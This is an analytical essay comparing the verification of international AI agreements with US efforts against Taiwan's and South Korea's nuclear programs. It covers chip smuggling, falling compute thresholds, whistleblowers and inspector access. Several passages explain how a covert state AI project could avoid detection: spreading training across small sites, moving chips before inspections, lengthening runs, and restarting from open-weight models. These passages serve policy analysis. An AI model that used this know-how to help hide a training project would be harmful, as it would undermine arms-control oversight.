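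Allies would also be useful as suppliers. An agreement would need some way to stop countries outside it from buying the hardware needed to train powerful models, and TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers sell products that are very hard to replace. In principle, the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could also use these products to press the United States, although Taiwan and South Korea would be putting their own defence at great risk.

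Two well-known proposals draw on nuclear history and make different assumptions about leverage. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe models his proposal on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. Member states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them. This assumes that the United States and its allies keep control of the chip supply, and that other countries value a share of the benefits more than their own projects. G42's choices since 2023 fit the second assumption fairly well, although G42 has never had to give up its ambitions.

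In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more pessimistic about rivals. They want nonproliferation measures mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Between the great powers they rely on deterrence, expecting each to sabotage any project that threatens to give the other a decisive lead. Dependence plays almost no part in this deterrence. That fits the nuclear record, since Washington never stopped a rival's nuclear program by threatening its loans or reactor fuel.

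Neither approach can rely on the chip supply forever, because developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability as training methods improve. Projects in smaller countries will eventually be able to match what only the leaders can do today. Restraint by American allies would then matter more, but withholding chips would be less effective at securing it.

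## Could a secret AI project be found and shut down as these programs were?

To build a bomb, South Korea and Taiwan needed a plant to separate plutonium, and they had to buy the plant or its parts abroad. When Washington closed Taiwan's program in 1988, it took away the reactor's heavy water and used fuel, and Taiwan filled the unfinished plant with concrete. The scientists kept their knowledge but could do little with it without plutonium. An AI project also needs a large physical facility, but it produces a computer file that its owners can copy.

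The table compares a reprocessing plant with the main things an AI project uses or produces.

| Object | What an outsider could see | What someone could remove | What the project could copy or rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant | Foreign purchases and a large shielded building | Fuel and equipment | Another plant, over several years |
| Chips | The first sale, but often not the final owner | The chips | Replacements, if someone sells or smuggles them |
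| Data centres | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | The servers | Another site, or many small ones |
| Power | Substations and grid demand | The grid connection | Generators on site |
| Staff | Hiring, publications and travel | Their jobs, but not their knowledge | New staff, and increasingly AI systems |
| Algorithms | Published papers | Almost nothing | The method, by anyone who learns it |
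| Trained models | Public releases | The copies that inspectors find | Any number of copies |

Data centres and their power supplies are the easiest parts of a secret AI project to find. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking for hidden ones with satellite and infrared images and with the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with these methods. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a covert project might leave a large money trail, which intelligence agencies could start following within a year.

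But finding a data centre reveals little about its purpose. A reprocessing plant made little economic sense in Taiwan, so the plant itself was evidence of a weapons program. Thousands of companies have ordinary reasons to own a data centre, and the same chips can run an existing model for customers one week and train a new one the next.

Chips are much easier to remove than used reactor fuel. Taiwan's fuel was so radioactive that shipping most of it took years, whereas a few workers can load servers onto a lorry in a day. Inspectors who found the right building could therefore clear it quickly, but a government that expected them could move the chips before they arrived.

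Research on algorithms leaves even less to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Still, a small AI experiment can yield a method that works at any scale, whereas South Korea's secret 1982 experiment yielded less than a gram of plutonium, far too little for a bomb.

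Trained models are the hardest part of an AI project to take back. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Chinese companies have published the best open-weight models, and Scher estimates that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the leading developers. A government that had to close its project could therefore start again from a public model. It would still need chips to run the model, and many of them to run it on a large scale.

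### The missing chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that people had smuggled advanced Nvidia chips to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia tool for detecting smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

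Huang did not say how many chips had gone missing. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers this the most important question of the hearings. Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. In the autumn of 2023, Washington blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singapore firm took over Megaspeed, and four days after that, Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

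Megaspeed then signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips. The sellers needed no export licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and investigators have yet to establish what happened to the chips.

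Washington learned that South Korea was buying a plant from France because the French government confirmed the deal. Nvidia, by contrast, sells huge numbers of identical chips, often through other companies, and can lose track of them after the first sale. The chip trade looks more like Pakistan's purchases of centrifuge parts, which Western governments noticed too late.

A Chinese company may not even need to import the chips. At the hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In November the administration began requiring licences for chip exports to these countries and two others, and barred China from renting large quantities of chips that it could not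 legally buy.

The new rules should make future shipments easier to track, but they do less about chips already abroad. Inspectors of an AI agreement would have to start without knowing how many chips there are or where they are, whereas nuclear inspectors start from a known stock of material.

### What falling compute needs do to detection

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Governments have used that number as a threshold for regulation, partly because only a large project could reach it. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a rule based on this threshold alone could miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*,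 2026). Anthropic supported the threshold as a starting point in a Californian law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

A satellite analyst looking for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need to find a site that draws roughly 46 megawatts, if the run used H100 chips and lasted 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Each chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations over the 100 days, so the run would take about 29,000 chips. The power estimate assumes about 1.6 kilowatts for each chip, which is what Microsoft's planned data centres in the UAE have for each H100 equivalent.

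The next table assumes, purely as an illustration, that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third every year.

| When the run takes place | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 46 megawatts |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 15 megawatts |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 5 megawatts |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.7 megawatts |

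A data centre that draws 46 megawatts is hard to disguise, but one that draws 1.7 megawatts could pass for a hospital or a small factory. A government could also train a model over a year instead of 100 days, which would cut the number of chips it needed by almost three quarters. Inspectors could lower their threshold, but each time they did, they would have to check more universities and businesses with nothing to hide.

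backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had said only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more, and that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. That is a fair objection. An agreement could still catch projects at the frontier while missing projects that reproduce last year's models. But if last year's models are already dangerous, this would be little comfort.

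The final training run is also a small part of a leading developer's computing. At two dollars per chip-hour, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but experiments also take a lot of compute. A secret project trying to overtake everyone would therefore need many more chips than the table indicates, while one that copied known methods could skip most of the experiments. Falling compute needs thus do more to help followers hide than to help leaders hide.

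### Who would replace Chang Hsien-yi?

In Taiwan, Washington relied on Chang as well as on its inspectors. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at exposing covert projects. He proposes anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than two billion dollars since 2010.

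The CIA approached Chang and, by his own account, took about four years to make him a regular informant, so he was not a whistleblower of this kind. He could travel to the United States, and his job involved dealing with Americans. A government that had studied his case would keep the staff of a secret AI project at home.

The number of people worth watching is fairly small. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have skills relevant to frontier AI, or only thousands counting just the technical staff of the leading companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that such experts are not working on covert projects. If a group of leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, that would be a useful clue.

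This advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. If each person on a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it each year, the chance that somebody would do so within a year would be over 99 per cent with 500 staff, 39 per cent with 50 and 5 per cent with five. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another, but a project that replaced most of its staff with AI would have far fewer potential informants. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project needs only compute.

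Intelligence agencies would still have other sources. In the 1970s the Americans heard about Taiwan's plans from European suppliers and diplomats, and today they could ask banks, cloud companies and equipment makers. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centres are the only inputs it needs that have much of a physical footprint.

### What would inspectors be allowed to see?

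Data centres could have blind spots like the unmonitored exit from Taiwan's fuel pond. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors visit during construction to make sure nobody builds a hidden room for undeclared chips. Scher would also put permanent auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

Some companies are already experimenting with outside inspection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR, which evaluates AI models, had deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at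 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors.

Anthropic had invited these inspectors, so inspectors from a rival country would probably see less. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the access needed to prove compliance also exposes secrets, and that better AI analysis makes this worse because inspectors can infer more from the same records. He describes the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

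Chips that report on their own use might reduce this problem. Daley describes hardware that could use cryptography to confirm what it had been used for without revealing how a company trained its model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that verifying others would require major investment.

Simpler accounting would also leave gaps. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job their chips run and publish the share that goes to improving AI. They admit that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that meant 6 per cent of a company's computing power could go unaccounted for, a company with the equivalent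 of half a million H100s could hide 30,000, enough for a 10²⁶ run in 100 days.

All these methods cover only chips that inspectors know about, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. His partial solution is to review the code for training runs at declared sites. Inspectors would then notice if a covert project invented a new technique in a small hidden laboratory and used it on a large monitored cluster, but not if it used the technique on hidden chips.

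Inspectors would also have to know what to measure. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The later stages caused the difference in scores, so inspectors who watched only the first would have missed it. They might test the finished model instead, but they would have to know it existed, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research calls evaluating the most advanced models a difficult problem.

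*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents. This early step falls far short of letting in each other's inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers including Chinese and Western specialists, describes three complementary approaches to verification, through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, but cautions that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

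### Would there be ten years?

Washington took about eleven years, from the 1977 agreement to 1988, to end Taiwan's work on reprocessing. The delay was not disastrous, because each step towards a bomb was slow and Taiwan still had no working separation plant in 1988.

A secret AI project would probably leave less time to find and stop it than the nuclear programs did. Training might take only a few months, though collecting chips, equipping a building and doing some research first could easily take a year or two. That may not be enough time, since three years after Nvidia certified Megaspeed, nobody has publicly accounted for the company's chips.

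Shorter projects require much better detection. In the earlier example, a 15 per cent chance of discovery each year gave an 80 per cent chance over ten years. To reach 80 per cent within three years, an intelligence service needs a 42 per cent chance each year. If the project can be detected only during a 100-day training run, the service needs a chance of about 39 per cent each month.

Inspectors also need time to prepare. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, governments could probably learn to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. A covert project that began today might finish before then. Daley considers a less demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would allow development to continue and mainly protect each side from surprise,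 but it too would depend on detecting undeclared runs soon enough.

A long pause would have the opposite problem. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for how governments might manage superintelligence, the world delays it until 2040. All AI research is public, and the deal relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. Governments would have to keep finding covert projects for over a decade, longer than it took to close Taiwan's program, while public research reduced the number of chips those projects needed. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, the 29,000 chips would fall to about 40 after six years. Restricting research would slow the decline, which is why Scher wants to verify research as well as chips, but small-scale research is the hardest activity for inspectors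 to see.

The best time to catch a secret AI project would be while it was still buying chips and building its data centre, much as Washington caught South Korea's plan to buy a French reprocessing plant before the plant was built. Once the project had trained a model, inspectors could shut down the data centre and remove every chip, but they could not be sure that nobody had already taken a copy of the model.
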